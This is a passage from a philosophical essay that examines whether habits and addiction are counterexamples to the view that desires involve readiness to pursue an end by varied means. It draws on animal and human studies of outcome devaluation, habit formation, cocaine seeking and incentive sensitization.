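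Time pressure made a large difference when the method of contact had changed. With less than half a second to respond, people were right 64 per cent of the time for organizations whose method had changed and 89 per cent for the others. With more than 0.8 seconds, they made the old response about 27 percentage points less often. When the reward had lost its value, people held back about 83 per cent of the time even in the shortest interval, and extra time didn't increase this. After Rafei and colleagues corrected for how readily people responded at all, extra time helped a little, but much less than with the changed method.

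This suggests that adjusting to a changed value and adjusting to a changed means are separate abilities. But Rafei and colleagues caution that the contrast could arise because the volunteers with the bored character had to do nothing, while the others had to do something different. Memory was also a problem, since someone who has forgotten what an act leads to can't stop doing it because the result is now worthless. At the start, the volunteers in the boredom task correctly answered 93 per cent of questions about which organization led to which reward. After training they answered only 79 per cent correctly, and those who remembered less tended to adjust less.

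### Testing for another means

Outcome devaluation tests whether an animal adjusts to a change in an outcome's value, not whether it would find another way to reach the same outcome. In Adams's version, the lever moves as easily as before and there is nothing else to press, so neither the rat that keeps pressing after 500 pellets nor the rat that stops after 100 has had a chance to show whether it would try something else.

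Theories of habit don't provide the missing evidence, because a stored value belongs to one act in one situation. A rat with a strong habit of pressing a lever may still know that pulling a chain produces the same pellets. Hardwick's volunteers likewise had a habit but knew the correct response. They pressed the old key when rushed and the correct one when they had slightly more time.

An experimenter could measure how readily rats use another means by jamming the lever. Some rats would first earn 100 pellets by pressing the lever, and others 500. The experimenter would then remove the lever and teach all the rats to pull a chain for the same pellets and push a pole for grain. This training should come after the lever training, because practice with several actions might prevent a habit from forming. In the test, the lever, chain and pole would all be present, but none would deliver food.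 The lever would move normally for half the rats and be jammed for the others.

A purely habitual rat would also leave the stuck lever for the chain, so that switch alone wouldn't show that a rat is goal-directed. If the rat's stored value is 0.9 for the lever and 0.6 for the chain, four fruitless attempts lower the lever's value to 0.59, below the chain's. The rat then switches without connecting either device with pellets. So before the test, half the rats in each group should fill up on pellets and half on grain. When the lever is stuck, a rat that chooses its means by what it wants will go to the chain if it is full of grain and to the pole if it is full of pellets. A rat that has only stored values will make the same choice whichever food it has just eaten.

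The rats with a working lever would provide the ordinary devaluation test, so the experiment could produce four patterns:

| Lever works: do rats full of pellets press less than rats full of grain? | Lever stuck: do they turn to the food they still want? | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | They adjust to changed value and are ready to use another means |
| No | Yes | Pressing is a habit, but they are ready to use another means |
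| Yes | No | They adjust to changed value but don't switch to another means |
| No | No | They are rigid in both ways |

If long training produced the pattern in the second row, a habit in the technical sense would be compatible with the flexibility requirement. The third row would be harder to reconcile with the requirement, because these rats seem to press the lever to get the pellets and yet don't look for pellets elsewhere. The experimenter would first have to check that they hadn't forgotten what the chain and the pole produce, as Rafei's volunteers partly forgot what the organizations led to. A simple way is to take the lever out again and see which device the rats choose. If they chose correctly without the lever but kept pushing it when it was there and stuck, they would be like the commuter who waits at the closed bridge although he knows about the tunnel.

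## Whether a habitual act expresses a desire

A nurse worked for ten years at a hospital across town and left the job in the spring. On a day off in June, she sets out in her car to buy tomato plants at a garden center. At a roundabout, she needs to go straight, but she is thinking about a quarrel with her sister and turns left, toward the hospital. She steers around a parked van and stops at a red light. She notices where she is only when she reaches the hospital gates, then swears and turns back.

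The nurse wants the tomato plants the whole time. At the hospital gates she doesn't have to decide again to get them, because she never changed her mind. Romdenh-Romluc, in *Force of Habit*, makes the same point about a cyclist who sets off for a picnic and absentmindedly turns toward work. The nurse's desire for the plants easily meets the flexibility requirement, since she can find a new way to the garden center from the hospital. But it doesn't explain the left turn, which took her away from the plants. If a desire explains the turn, it must be a desire for something along that road. That desire would be a counterexample to the requirement only if she were not ready to pursue it in any other way.

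### A cue and a response

Many psychologists who study habits would say that the nurse's left turn expresses no desire she has now. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021), in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, argue that when people repeat a rewarded act in the same surroundings, their memory comes to link the surroundings directly to the act. On this view, seeing the roundabout brought the left turn to the nurse's mind, and she wasn't paying enough attention to stop herself. On working days the turn was "goal aligned", in that it took her where she wanted to go. But even then she need not have had work in mind, consciously or unconsciously, just as people don't think of safety each time they reach for a seatbelt.

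Some of the evidence comes from runners. Frequent runners detected the words "running" and "jogging" more quickly after experimenters showed them the names of places where they usually ran, too briefly for them to notice. Priming them with their own goals for running had no such effect, though it did bring running to mind for people who ran only occasionally. In an earlier experiment by Aarts and Dijksterhuis, however, a habitual response came to mind only after the experimenters had primed a relevant goal. Neal, Wood and Quinn (2006) discuss that experiment in *Habits*, with some doubts.

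In another study, moviegoers with a strong popcorn habit went on eating stale popcorn, although they said they disliked it. When people with the same habit watched music videos in a meeting room, they ate more of the fresh popcorn than the stale. Jan De Houwer suggested that regular moviegoers may value eating popcorn as part of going to the movies. Wood and colleagues replied that the moviegoers would then have reported liking the stale popcorn more. This reply is unconvincing, because a guest can eat dry wedding cake for the sake of the occasion without liking it any better.

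A study of students who moved to a new university is more helpful. When the place where they exercised changed, students with strong exercise habits kept exercising only if they also strongly intended to. When the setting was much the same, for example an indoor track at both universities, they kept exercising whatever they intended. Similarly, nobody would expect the nurse to end up at the hospital if she had set out for the garden center from her brother's house across town, whereas a woman who wanted to get to the hospital would head there from either house.

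### A competing goal

Kruglanski and Szumowska (2020), in *Habitual Behavior Is Goal-Driven*, argue that every habit has a purpose. They say that people do adjust their habits when rewards change, but more slowly, because they pay less attention to the consequences. (Slow adjustment is weak evidence for a goal, since a habit's stored value also changes gradually.) They think a habit that persists after it stops serving its original goal has probably become attached to a different one.

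They apply this to a person who means to go shopping but drives home. According to the blogger Neuroskeptic (2020) in *Are There Purposeless Behaviors?*, they explain the drive home as the result of two competing goals. The person intends to shop, but the situation activates the goal of going home, and the person acts on that goal unless they exert enough control.

This explanation is less natural for the nurse. Most people have a standing desire to be at home, but her desire to get to work at the hospital ended when she left the job. We would have to say that it came back at the roundabout and vanished again at the gates. Habit can also lead people to act against the desire it normally serves, even while they still have that desire. Kalis and Ometto (2019), in *An Anscombean Perspective on Habitual Action*, retell a story about Soviet soldiers who landed in Cuba on a secret mission and marched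 away in perfect formation. The soldiers presumably still wanted to be good soldiers, but a good soldier would have slouched to keep the mission secret.

Wood and colleagues object that nobody could refute the goal account, because somebody can always propose another goal, however many a researcher rules out. Neuroskeptic also doubts that the account makes different predictions. Kalis and Ometto raise a similar problem for philosophers who explain habits by unconscious beliefs and intentions. They ask what justifies assuming that these are present. On their own view, an intentional action makes sense to the agent as something she is doing. If a passenger had asked the nurse at the red light why she was going this way, she would have said she wasn't, and turned round. On a working day, she would have said she was going to work.

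The flexibility requirement suggests a way to test the goal account. Even unconscious goals should be open to different means, as Kruglanski himself has argued. For example, a hungry person with an unconscious goal of comfort might choose pizza, fried chicken or pie. In an experiment that Wood and colleagues describe, the correct choices in a task changed several times without warning. People primed with an achievement goal adapted, while the others persisted with choices that no longer worked.

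Suppose a line of trucks blocks the left exit and the nurse drives past it, still daydreaming. If she has the goal of getting to the hospital, she should take the next left or go round again. If the roundabout only triggers a turn, she will probably carry straight on to the garden center. The next left has to be a road she knows but has never used, because otherwise taking it might be another habit. The test could still fail if the trucks interrupt her daydream, since she would then drive to the garden center on either account.

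Both sides also discuss a professor who walks to the usual door of his office building, although he knows it is closed for renovation, and then goes in by another. On the goal account, a leftover goal of using the old entrance overrode his goal of using the new one. But he seems content to get in by the other door, which suggests he wanted to get into the building. Saying he wanted to get in *by the old door* is like saying the commuter at the closed bridge wanted to get to work *over the bridge*.

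The two sides also disagree about reaction times. De Houwer and his colleagues trained people to earn points by pressing a left or right key for different pictures of fruit, then told them that the points had changed. People switched to the newly correct keys, and the experimenters took this as a sign that people had been pursuing points all along. Wood and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that people were about a fifth of a second slower on the items meant to produce habits, a difference that disappeared over 36 trials. They think people were slower because they had to hold back the old response. In *Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits*, De Houwer's group calls this reanalysis misleading and says that a finer one supports the goal account. But even if the delay is real, people could have had a habit and a goal at the same time, as the nurse did when she drove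 to work.

### The habit as the explanation

The philosopher Bill Pollard explains habitual acts without mentioning any desire. In *Habits in Action* (2002), he defines habitual action as behavior that is repeated, automatic, and under the agent's control, so that she is responsible for it. One of the examples in *Explaining Actions With Habits* (2006) is a driver who misses a turning because she carries straight on "out of habit". The explanation refers to a pattern in her own behavior that repetition has made automatic. Similarly, the nurse turned left because she always had for ten years. Since that is a fact about her, the turn is her own action and not something that merely happened to her.

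Romdenh-Romluc argues that such a turn is an action because we can blame the cyclist if she knocks over a child on the wrong road, and because she can stop when she notices her mistake. The argument from blame is weak, since we would also blame a driver who fell asleep at the wheel, and falling asleep is hardly an action. The argument from control is better. Romdenh-Romluc draws on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that habits change how the world looks. After years of taking a road, a person sees it as the way to go, and seeing it that way can guide her without thought.

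But an action can be the nurse's own without expressing a desire to reach the place it leads to. According to Bermúdez and Felletti's *Introduction* to a journal issue on habitual action (2021), Pollard also argues that habitual actions acquire a purpose of their own through repetition, but he doesn't clearly explain what gives them this purpose. A theory of Ruth Millikan's could help explain it. As Butterfill presents the theory in *Two kinds of purposive action*, an action has the function of doing what earlier actions of the same type did if those successes explain why the agent does it now. The nurse still makes her left turns because they got her to work for ten years, so this turn has the function of getting her to the hospital. But a function in this sense isn't a desire. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts did so, even if its owner has never heard of circulation.

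Butterfill argues that people perform some purposive actions because they are aware of reasons for them, and others without such awareness. Someone who runs for the last bus may not know whether she hopes to reach it before it leaves or hopes the driver will see her and wait, but she has a purpose, which is to catch the bus. The nurse's turn looks similar, because she wasn't thinking about reasons either. However, Butterfill doesn't count a learned response as purposive if associations are enough to explain it, so we can call the turn purposive in his sense only if we already know that the nurse had the purpose of getting to the hospital.

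### Steering round the van

The nurse's drive was not completely rigid, since she steered round a van that had never been there before. This matters for Ryle's (1949) contrast between habits and intelligent capacities in *The Concept of Mind*. Ryle thought that each performance of a habit copies the ones before it, whereas someone who uses an intelligent capacity adjusts what she does in light of earlier performances. For example, a cook who put too much salt in last week's soup puts less in this week's.

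Bermúdez and Felletti reply that habitual actions are not exact copies. People pick up coffee cups out of habit, but they adjust their reach and grip to each cup. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, also finds Ryle's division between habits and skills problematic. In Ryle's defense, avoiding a van is different from learning from earlier trips. If the nurse drives to the hospital by mistake on three days off in a row, she has learned nothing from the first two, however well she avoids the vans. She repeats the same turns but not the same hand movements, so Ryle's description fits her route much better than her steering.

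Her steering around the van does express a desire, because she doesn't want to hit it and would have braked instead if a bus had been coming the other way. She was daydreaming then, just as she was when she turned left, so an act can be automatic and still express a desire. But we can't tell from her steering where she wants to go, because she would have avoided the van in the same way on the road to the garden center.

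Other corrections do keep her on the route to the hospital. Suppose the van forces her out of the lane for the hospital and she moves back into it without thinking. This is persistence, which Barandiaran and Rama accept as an alternative to changing strategy. But it doesn't satisfy the flexibility requirement, because she returns to the same means and may not be ready to use another.

Barandiaran and Rama would need more than that correction to call the drive goal-directed, because they also set conditions on how behavior begins and ends. A person who reaches her goal should move on to whatever she wanted it for. If she fails, she should adjust, try something else, or give up in a way that makes sense given her other goals. They exclude blind repetition, as when a shocked soldier keeps pulling the trigger of an empty gun. The nurse swears when she gets to the hospital. If she had wanted to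 get there, arriving would have been a success, but she treats it as a mistake. People do sometimes regret getting what they wanted, but a dieter who regrets eating a whole cake at least enjoyed it, while the nurse takes no pleasure in arriving, even for a moment.

### Wanting coffee at ten

Habits can also produce desires. A woman who has had coffee at ten every working day for years starts to want it at ten. If the machine is broken, she borrows some instant coffee or walks to a café. The time of day triggers this habitual desire as automatically as the roundabout triggered the nurse's turn, but she can satisfy it in many ways. Her colleague has a habit of going to the machine at ten but no habitual desire for coffee. He usually lets his coffee go cold, and if the machine is broken, he returns to his desk and doesn't miss it.

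Both of them would probably say that they went to the machine because they wanted coffee. But people's explanations of their own habits are not very reliable. *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, by Wood and colleagues, describes a study of 112 American students who drank coffee. Eight times a day for a week, the students reported how tired they were, where they were, and whether they had drunk any coffee. Habit and tiredness had about equally large effects on their drinking, but the students attributed it much more to tiredness, even when the researchers paid them to be accurate. This doesn't show that they didn't want the coffee, since a student with a habitual desire for it would also drink it most reliably at her usual time and place. We would learn more by watching what she does when the machine breaks.

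A person can also have a habit and a desire that lead to the same act. The man who locks his front door every night without thinking also wants it locked. If the key snapped, he would push a chair against the door and call a locksmith. The desire may play no part in his turning the key tonight, as Wood and colleagues would say. The flexibility requirement allows this because it concerns what a person who wants something is ready to do, not what causes each of his acts.

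### Habits that could refute the requirement

Some habitual acts don't express a desire. *The Problem of Action meets Habitual Processes*, a set of lecture notes, mentions students who often went to their university's sports stadium. They spoke more loudly when they saw a picture of it, although their motivation to speak loudly hadn't changed. The nurse's wrong turn is probably similar, though the case is less clear because driving somewhere looks more purposeful than talking loudly. If she would have taken an unfamiliar road to get to the hospital, she did want to go there, but she would also have met the requirement.

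A habit can also hide a person's readiness to use other means. The same notes describe someone who has learned to exercise as soon as the alarm rings. A new partner sleeps later, and the person now cares only about not disturbing them, but one morning starts exercising anyway. After a moment's thought, this person would lie still or exercise in another room. The habit is a mask, like the rope that holds the flexible dog at gate A. For habits, attention is a fairly good way to tell a mask from a real lack of readiness. If people are ready to act differently as soon as they notice what they are doing, without learning anything new, the habit was only hiding their readiness. Hardwick's volunteers passed a similar test when they pressed the correct key after a fraction of a second more.

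A habit would refute the requirement only if it persisted while the person was paying attention and still wanted the outcome. The commuter at the closed bridge would be an example if he sat at the barrier every morning, alert and upset about being late, but couldn't bring himself to take the tunnel or ask for a lift. Ordinary habits don't refute the requirement, because people usually change course once they notice the obstacle.

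## Addiction and flexible drug-seeking

Addiction looks like a more promising counterexample to the flexibility requirement than ordinary habit does, because people with an addiction often know what they are doing and carry on. Suppose a man pours a drink he promised not to have, wants it badly, and knows the consequences. If his drinking has become a fixed response that he can't vary, the requirement is false. But if his wife has emptied the bottle, he may well walk to the shop, and if the shop is shut, ring a friend.

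### From choice to habit to compulsion

The neuroscientists Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins argued in 2005 that addiction develops in stages. At first a person takes a drug for its effects. After many repetitions, seeking and taking the drug become a habit in the technical sense. In some people the habit then becomes a compulsion, meaning that it continues despite serious harm. On their theory, the front of the brain normally helps people override habits, but it no longer does so reliably in people who have developed the compulsion.

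Lüscher, Robbins and Everitt (2020), in *The transition to compulsion in addiction*, stress that only a small proportion of people who repeatedly use addictive drugs become compulsive. Ersche (2024), in *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction*, estimates that 15 to 20 per cent of drug users develop an addiction, and adds that most people can break their drug habits. She thinks habits form more easily when people learn them under stress or the influence of drugs.

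According to the theory, early drug-seeking depends on the ventral (lower) part of the striatum, and habitual drug-seeking depends on the dorsolateral (upper and outer) part. The striatum is a structure deep in the brain that helps control movement and motivation. *Dorsal Striatal Circuits for Habits, Compulsions and Addictions*, a 2019 review, describes an experiment in which rats kept seeking drug-related cues despite punishment, but stopped after researchers inactivated their dorsolateral striatum.

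Much of the behavioral evidence also comes from punishing rats. Everitt (2014), in *Neural and psychological mechanisms underlying compulsive drug seeking habits and drug memories*, describes two procedures. In one, a fifth of the rats that had taken cocaine for 100 days kept responding for it despite mild foot shocks. Rats with 40 days' experience did not. In the other, rats pressed one lever to get access to a second lever that delivered cocaine. The experimenters then made the first lever lead unpredictably, on half the trials, to a shock and no cocaine. Every rat with only a brief history of taking cocaine stopped seeking it. *Neurobehavioral Precursors of Compulsive Cocaine Seeking in Dual Frontostriatal Circuits* (2023) reports a similar minority of persistent rats. When shocks began, 18 per cent of the rats were highly compulsive, and the rest were split equally between a middle and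 a low group.

These results show that some rats will put up with pain for cocaine, but not why. A rat may press out of habit, or because it wants cocaine enough to accept the shock. *Punishment resistance for cocaine is associated with inflexible habits in rats* (2023) uses outcome devaluation with cocaine to link punishment resistance to habit. The reported association supports the habit theory, especially since punishment usually suppresses ordinary habits.

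But a rat with only one lever for seeking cocaine, like a dog in the yard with one gate, can't show whether it would use another means. An experimenter could teach rats that pulling a chain leads to the same cocaine, then shock them only for pressing the lever. A rat that switched to the chain would show that it was ready to change its means, however many shocks it had accepted when it had no choice. If a rat kept pressing the lever even though it knew about the chain and still wanted cocaine, its behavior would be a serious problem for the flexibility requirement.

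### A new puzzle every day

*Are cocaine-seeking “habits” necessary for the development of addiction-like behavior in rats?* (Singer, Fadanelli and colleagues, 2017) came closer to testing this. The researchers observed that most laboratory rats get a drug by repeating the same response, which readily produces habits, whereas people who use drugs have to raise money, find a seller and agree on a price, often in difficult circumstances. So Singer and colleagues designed a task that rats could not keep solving with the same sequence of movements.

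The experiment used 34 male rats. Each cage contained a wheel, an ordinary lever, a hole for the rat's nose, and a second lever that delivered cocaine into a vein. The cocaine lever came out only when the rat had solved that day's puzzle. In one puzzle, the rat had to press the ordinary lever four times and then turn the wheel twice. A tone sounded after the fourth press and again after the second turn. If the rat pressed a fifth time, or put its nose in the hole when it should have turned the wheel, it had to start again. Once it succeeded, it had five minutes to take cocaine, then waited 25 minutes before trying the same puzzle again.

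The rats got a new puzzle every day for 20 days, with up to ten attempts a day. The first three puzzles required only one response, and the last seven required five or six. The rats made a higher proportion of correct responses later in the day, so they weren't responding at random. But by the end of a day only about 45 per cent of their responses were correct, and they started each new day no better than the one before. They kept having to restart, but they worked at the puzzles faster over the four weeks.

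Before and after those weeks, Singer and colleagues measured how much the rats would do for cocaine. In one test they reduced the dose every ten minutes, so a rat had to press more and more to get the same amount, and worked out the most presses it would make per unit of cocaine to keep up its preferred intake. In another, each dose came with a shock, which grew stronger every ten minutes. They also counted how often the rats pressed when no cocaine was available. They classed a rat as addiction-prone if it was in the top third on at least two of these three measures. Of the 15 rats that completed all the tests, five qualified.

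| Measure | Five addiction-prone rats | Other ten rats |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of working at the puzzles | Rose | No significant rise |
| Highest price paid for cocaine | Rose a lot | Rose less |
| Strongest shock accepted | Rose | No rise |
| Preferred amount when cocaine cost almost nothing | No significant change | No significant change |
| Pressing for a light that used to accompany cocaine | Strong return | Weaker return |

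The two groups had scored alike on the price and shock measures before the puzzles began. But Singer and colleagues chose the addiction-prone rats by their later scores on these measures, and a group chosen for high final scores will tend to show a larger apparent rise. How fast the rats worked and how they responded to the light are better evidence, since neither was used to select them. The experiment also had no group that took cocaine on the same schedule without puzzles, so it can't show whether the puzzles made addiction-like behavior more or less likely. It does show that rats can develop such behavior without first settling into one fixed way of seeking the drug.

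The brain results fit this conclusion. Everitt and Robbins's theory links dopamine, a chemical messenger, to both the early and the habitual stage. If the rats' seeking had become habitual, blocking dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum should have reduced it. Singer and colleagues injected a dopamine-blocking drug there in seven rats. A low dose increased their cocaine-seeking, and a higher dose had no effect. In eight other rats, they injected the drug into the core of the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, and both doses reduced seeking. The groups were small, and Singer and colleagues analyzed only the first attempt on each test day. They also gave the rats the same puzzle on every test day to compare doses, so these days were less varied than the rest of the experiment.

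When Singer and colleagues presented their work, some listeners suggested that the rats had formed a habit of solving puzzles. They reply that this isn't a habit in the technical sense, because the rats had to keep adjusting. This seems right, but a simple rule could account for much of the adjustment. A rat could work at one device until it hears the tone, then work at another until it hears the tone again. With three devices there are only six possible orders, and the rat never has to count. The *Portia* spider's detours come from a rule of roughly this kind.

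When the experimenters turned off the tones for six of the rats, their seeking fell to the level normal during the breaks, although the correct sequence would still have brought out the cocaine lever. Singer and colleagues take this as evidence that the rats were sensitive to the consequences of what they did. But the rule would also explain the drop, because a rat that relied on the tone to know when to change devices would not have known when to change without it.

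The rats also didn't strictly have to solve the puzzle. If a rat failed for ten minutes on its first attempt of the day, or fifteen minutes on a later one, its next response brought out the cocaine lever anyway. And a rat that relied only on stored values for its actions would still switch to another action when one stopped producing a reward, just as it would switch from a jammed lever to a chain. Trial and error therefore doesn't prove that the rats chose their actions because they wanted cocaine.

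The best evidence that they did comes from twelve other rats, which solved similar puzzles for food. These rats worked at the puzzles less after eating a large helping of the same pellets, even though no pellets were available during the test. But Singer and colleagues didn't compare them with rats that had filled up on a different food, and they never made cocaine itself worthless to the rats. They also admit they can't say whether pressing the cocaine lever became a habit, though they doubt it because the rats took four or five doses in the first minute and then mostly stopped.

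Still, unlike the dog that only uses gate A, these rats tried other routes to the cocaine when the previous day's route was closed, and they tried harder as the weeks went on. Judging by their behavior, they meet the flexibility requirement, even if a fairly simple process produces that behavior. People who use drugs meet it much more clearly, because they raise money for a dose without a tone to mark their progress.

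### "Wanting" without liking

If habit doesn't explain why the rats worked harder, a theory that Robinson and Berridge first published in 1993 might. They defend it in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024). (Terry Robinson also worked on the puzzle experiment.) They think addiction mainly changes the drug's pull on a person, which they call incentive salience. This pull makes a reward, or anything associated with it, catch the person's attention and draw her toward it. They write "wanting" in quotation marks for this pull because it can work without a person's awareness and against her considered wishes.

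According to their theory, repeated but intermittent drug use makes vulnerable people's dopamine systems react more strongly to the drug and its cues. This change, called sensitization, can last for years after a person stops using. The theory also holds that dopamine produces "wanting" rather than pleasure. If these claims are true, a former user who sees a familiar pipe may feel a stronger urge than she did as a beginner, without expecting to enjoy the drug more.

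The first evidence that dopamine doesn't produce pleasure came from rats' facial expressions. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, as human babies do. Researchers destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant parts of some rats' brains, after which the rats never ate or drank on their own. But the rats still licked their lips as usual when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more, but they showed no more sign of liking it.

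Wanting and liking can also separate in people. In a study that followed drinkers for ten years, those who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and steady. In another experiment, cocaine users could press a button for a very weak dose of cocaine or a button for salt water. They felt no effect from either and insisted that both were worthless, yet they pressed the cocaine button more. In the most extreme case, researchers stimulated the amygdala, a part of the brain, whenever a rat came near a rod that gave it painful shocks. The rats kept going back to touch the rod and climbed over a barrier to reach it.

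One could doubt that a pull of this kind is a desire. Robinson and Berridge call cues with strong incentive salience "motivational magnets", which recalls the iron filings that James contrasted with Romeo. Some drug users pick up pebbles because they look like pieces of the drug. If incentive salience only drew people toward the nearest cue, a defender of the flexibility requirement could deny that it was wanting in the ordinary sense.

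But its effects are often much more flexible than that. Some people with Parkinson's disease who take L-Dopa, a drug that the brain converts into dopamine, begin to crave it and take far more than their doctors prescribed, though they don't like it more than other patients do. Sometimes they visit several neurologists to collect extra prescriptions. A patient who finds a second neurologist because the first has refused her is, like Romeo at the wall, finding another way to get what she wants. She has to remember what she is after, work out who else could supply it, and perhaps think of a story to tell him. A cue may trigger the craving, but she then uses what she knows to get the drug.

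Robinson and Berridge also argue that habit can't explain why addiction is compulsive. They retell a story by the psychologist Edwin Guthrie, who told a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid smoking. The visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking. He had lit the cigarette automatically on finishing the apple. Nothing compelled him, and he might have put it out as soon as he noticed. To explain compulsion, Everitt and others have suggested that an addictive habit has a special "Must Do!" quality. Robinson and Berridge reply that if this quality is motivational, then the motivation explains the compulsion and the habit adds little.

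Critics of the habit theory of addiction have a point, but they may underrate the theory, because a smoker can have both a habit and a desire. A smoker who lights up without noticing may also walk two miles in the rain for cigarettes when the packet is empty.

### Sweet water and company

In most experiments with rats, the animals have nothing worth doing in the cage except taking the drug, so a rat that takes it constantly may not be doing so compulsively. The neuroscientists Hyman and Malenka complained in 2001 that such experiments hardly model compulsion "when the alternative to self-administration is solitude in a shoebox cage". Ahmed (2012) starts from their objection in *The Science of Making Drug-Addicted Animals*.

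In *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine?* (2026), Hanna Pickard, a philosopher who has also worked in a therapeutic community, rejects both the view that addiction is a brain disease and the view that it is a moral failing. In her account, people keep using drugs for many different reasons, even when it does them great harm. Some are trying to cope with suffering, some want to harm themselves or even die, and some have come to think of themselves as addicts. Their social and economic circumstances matter a great deal, and brain pathology may matter too. If a caged rat presses for cocaine because its cage contains nothing better, the lack of alternatives helps explain its behavior, as does the drug.

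Rats that have an alternative behave very differently. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) let rats choose eight times a day between a lever that delivered cocaine and one that gave 20 seconds' access to saccharin-sweetened water. The rats tried each lever twice before choosing, and 94 per cent preferred the sweet water. Raising the cocaine dose sixfold made no difference, and requiring four times as many lever presses for both rewards strengthened the preference for sweet water.

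Rats with more experience of cocaine also preferred sweet water to cocaine. Lenoir and colleagues gave 11 rats access to cocaine for six hours a day over three weeks, and the rats' daily intake rose from about 7 to 26 milligrams. After ten days of choosing between cocaine and sweet water, none of them preferred cocaine. Another 24 rats had learned to prefer the cocaine lever when the other lever gave nothing. Once the other lever gave sweet water, only two of them still preferred cocaine.

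Access to another rat is an equally effective alternative to drugs. *The impact of social variables in preclinical models of cocaine abuse* (2021) reports that in the original version of the experiment with company, the rats first lived in pairs, and one rat in each pair later learned to press a lever for access to the other. *What does a dollar mean to you?* (2025) describes a later study by Venniro and colleagues in which every rat chose company over cocaine every time, unless the company came after a long delay or with a punishment. In earlier work, rats also preferred company to heroin and methamphetamine.

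These experiments offer the rats another *end*, sweet water, rather than another means of getting cocaine. A rat that chooses sweet water is like a man who is on his way to the pub when a friend invites him to the cinema. If he goes, we learn something about how much he wanted a drink compared with a film, but we don't learn that he had no desire for a drink, or what he would have done if the pub had been shut. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* (2010) describes an experiment that gradually increased the number of lever presses required for sweet water, up to 16 times the number for cocaine, to find the point at which rats switched to cocaine. They presumably had some desire for cocaine all along, or they would have had no reason to switch.

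For people, though, the distinction depends on what they use the drug for. Suppose a man drinks because he is lonely. If his goal is to feel less lonely, drinking is one means and an evening with friends is another, so he changes his means when he goes out with them and leaves the bottle at home. If he has come to want alcohol for its own sake, the same evening is a competing end. Pickard's account suggests that both kinds of case are common, so a person's behavior may look rigid or flexible depending on whether we think he wants the drug or the relief. Observing whether he still wants a drink in good company would help us decide.

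The choice experiments also don't prove that the rats chose flexibly. Vandaele, Vouillac-Mendoza and Ahmed (2019), in *Inflexible habitual decision-making during choice between cocaine and a nondrug alternative*, offered 25 thirsty rats plain water or cocaine, and 96 per cent preferred water. The experimenters then let the rats drink freely before and between choices. The rats kept choosing water, although about half the time they didn't drink it. They came to prefer cocaine only after several such sessions. A rat may therefore turn down cocaine out of habit, and someone who saw only its choices could mistake this for self-control.

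Defenders of the compulsion theory can accept most of these results, because they never claimed that every rat becomes compulsive. Ahmed, who doubts that most rats can become addicted, estimates that about 15 per cent still prefer the drug when they have an alternative. This is close to the fifth of rats that kept taking cocaine despite shocks in the experiments Everitt describes. In *The Development of a Preference for Cocaine over Food Identifies Individual Rats*, Perry, Westenbroek and Becker (2013) provide some evidence that rats that come to prefer cocaine to food pellets also behave more like addicts in other ways.

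But the similar percentages don't show that the same rats would fail both tests. Ahmed estimates that all rats with long daily access to cocaine resist punishment to some extent, but that only 15 per cent prefer the drug to something else. Accepting a shock for the drug when there is nothing else to do seems a much weaker sign of compulsion than giving up something good for it. Neither test shows whether the rat would look for another way to get the drug.

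### An end that is hard to give up

Habit theorists allow for more flexibility than their critics sometimes suggest. Ersche writes that the theory doesn't turn people with addictions into "autonomous robots", and that drug use need not always be habitual. Use may become a habit when a person always takes the drug in the same setting, but she may pursue an unexpected opportunity to use it as a goal. Ersche thinks either kind of use can get out of control. Hogarth (2020), in *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*, goes further and argues that goals explain addiction better than habits do. In his view, people who are dependent value the drug too highly, especially when they feel bad, and choose it for that reason.

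Choice theorists conclude from evidence of this kind that addiction is never really compulsive. People with an addiction can often resist for a while, and vouchers for staying off cocaine help many of them abstain for long periods. Robinson and Berridge accept that taking drugs is not involuntary in the way that being blown over by the wind is. They propose instead that a motivational compulsion works through a person's choices by distorting them, and they compare this to starvation. A starving man can refuse food once or several times, but he dreams about it, can't take his eyes off it, and will probably not refuse every time. It would be strange to call his hunger a habit, or to expect him to stop looking for food because the nearest bakery was closed.

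Desire for a drug and self-control may each have several components that don't rise and fall together. After four weeks of puzzles, Singer's rats would work harder for cocaine, but they took no more of it when it required almost no effort. The addiction-prone rats responded more strongly than the others to the light that had accompanied cocaine, but both groups resumed pressing to a similar extent after a dose they hadn't pressed for. Control also varies with the situation. Flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave a cigarette during a long flight until the plane nears its destination, so a smoker's restraint in the air is a poor guide to her restraint after landing.

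The strength of a desire is separate from its flexibility. A person could score high on all these measures of strength whether she is ready to try many ways of getting what she wants or only one. A strong desire may make people more inventive, as it seems to with the patients who go from one neurologist to another, but it might also narrow a person's attention so much that she overlooks an easier route.

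Ordinary goals can also be hard to give up. In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Holton, Niv and O'Reilly describe an experiment in which adults and children chose between two goals and only then learned what each would require. They tended to stay with their first choice, although they hadn't yet put anything into it. In another experiment, people working toward a goal increasingly ignored news about better alternatives, but still responded when their own goal lost value. Holton and colleagues argue that this stubbornness is often useful because it saves people from constantly reconsidering and protects their plans from passing temptations.

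Their example is someone who has decided to make lasagne. If his usual shop has run out of pasta sheets, he may drive to another one, even though cooking something else would be easier. He is flexible about how to get the ingredients but stubborn about the dish. A heroin user who crosses the city because her usual dealer has been arrested shows the same pattern. She differs from the cook in how much she loses by pursuing her goal, and often in her attitude toward it. He is glad to have stuck to his plan, while she may sincerely want to be rid of hers. Stubbornness usually helps people keep to their plans despite temptation, but she is stubborn in pursuing the temptation itself.

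The evidence therefore favors describing addiction as a desire for an end that is hard to give up, pursued by varied means. This description applies more to seeking drugs than to taking them. Once people have the drug, they may prepare and take it the same way every time, sometimes without noticing, as Guthrie did when he lit his cigarette. But someone with a fixed routine for smoking can still be very flexible about finding something to smoke.

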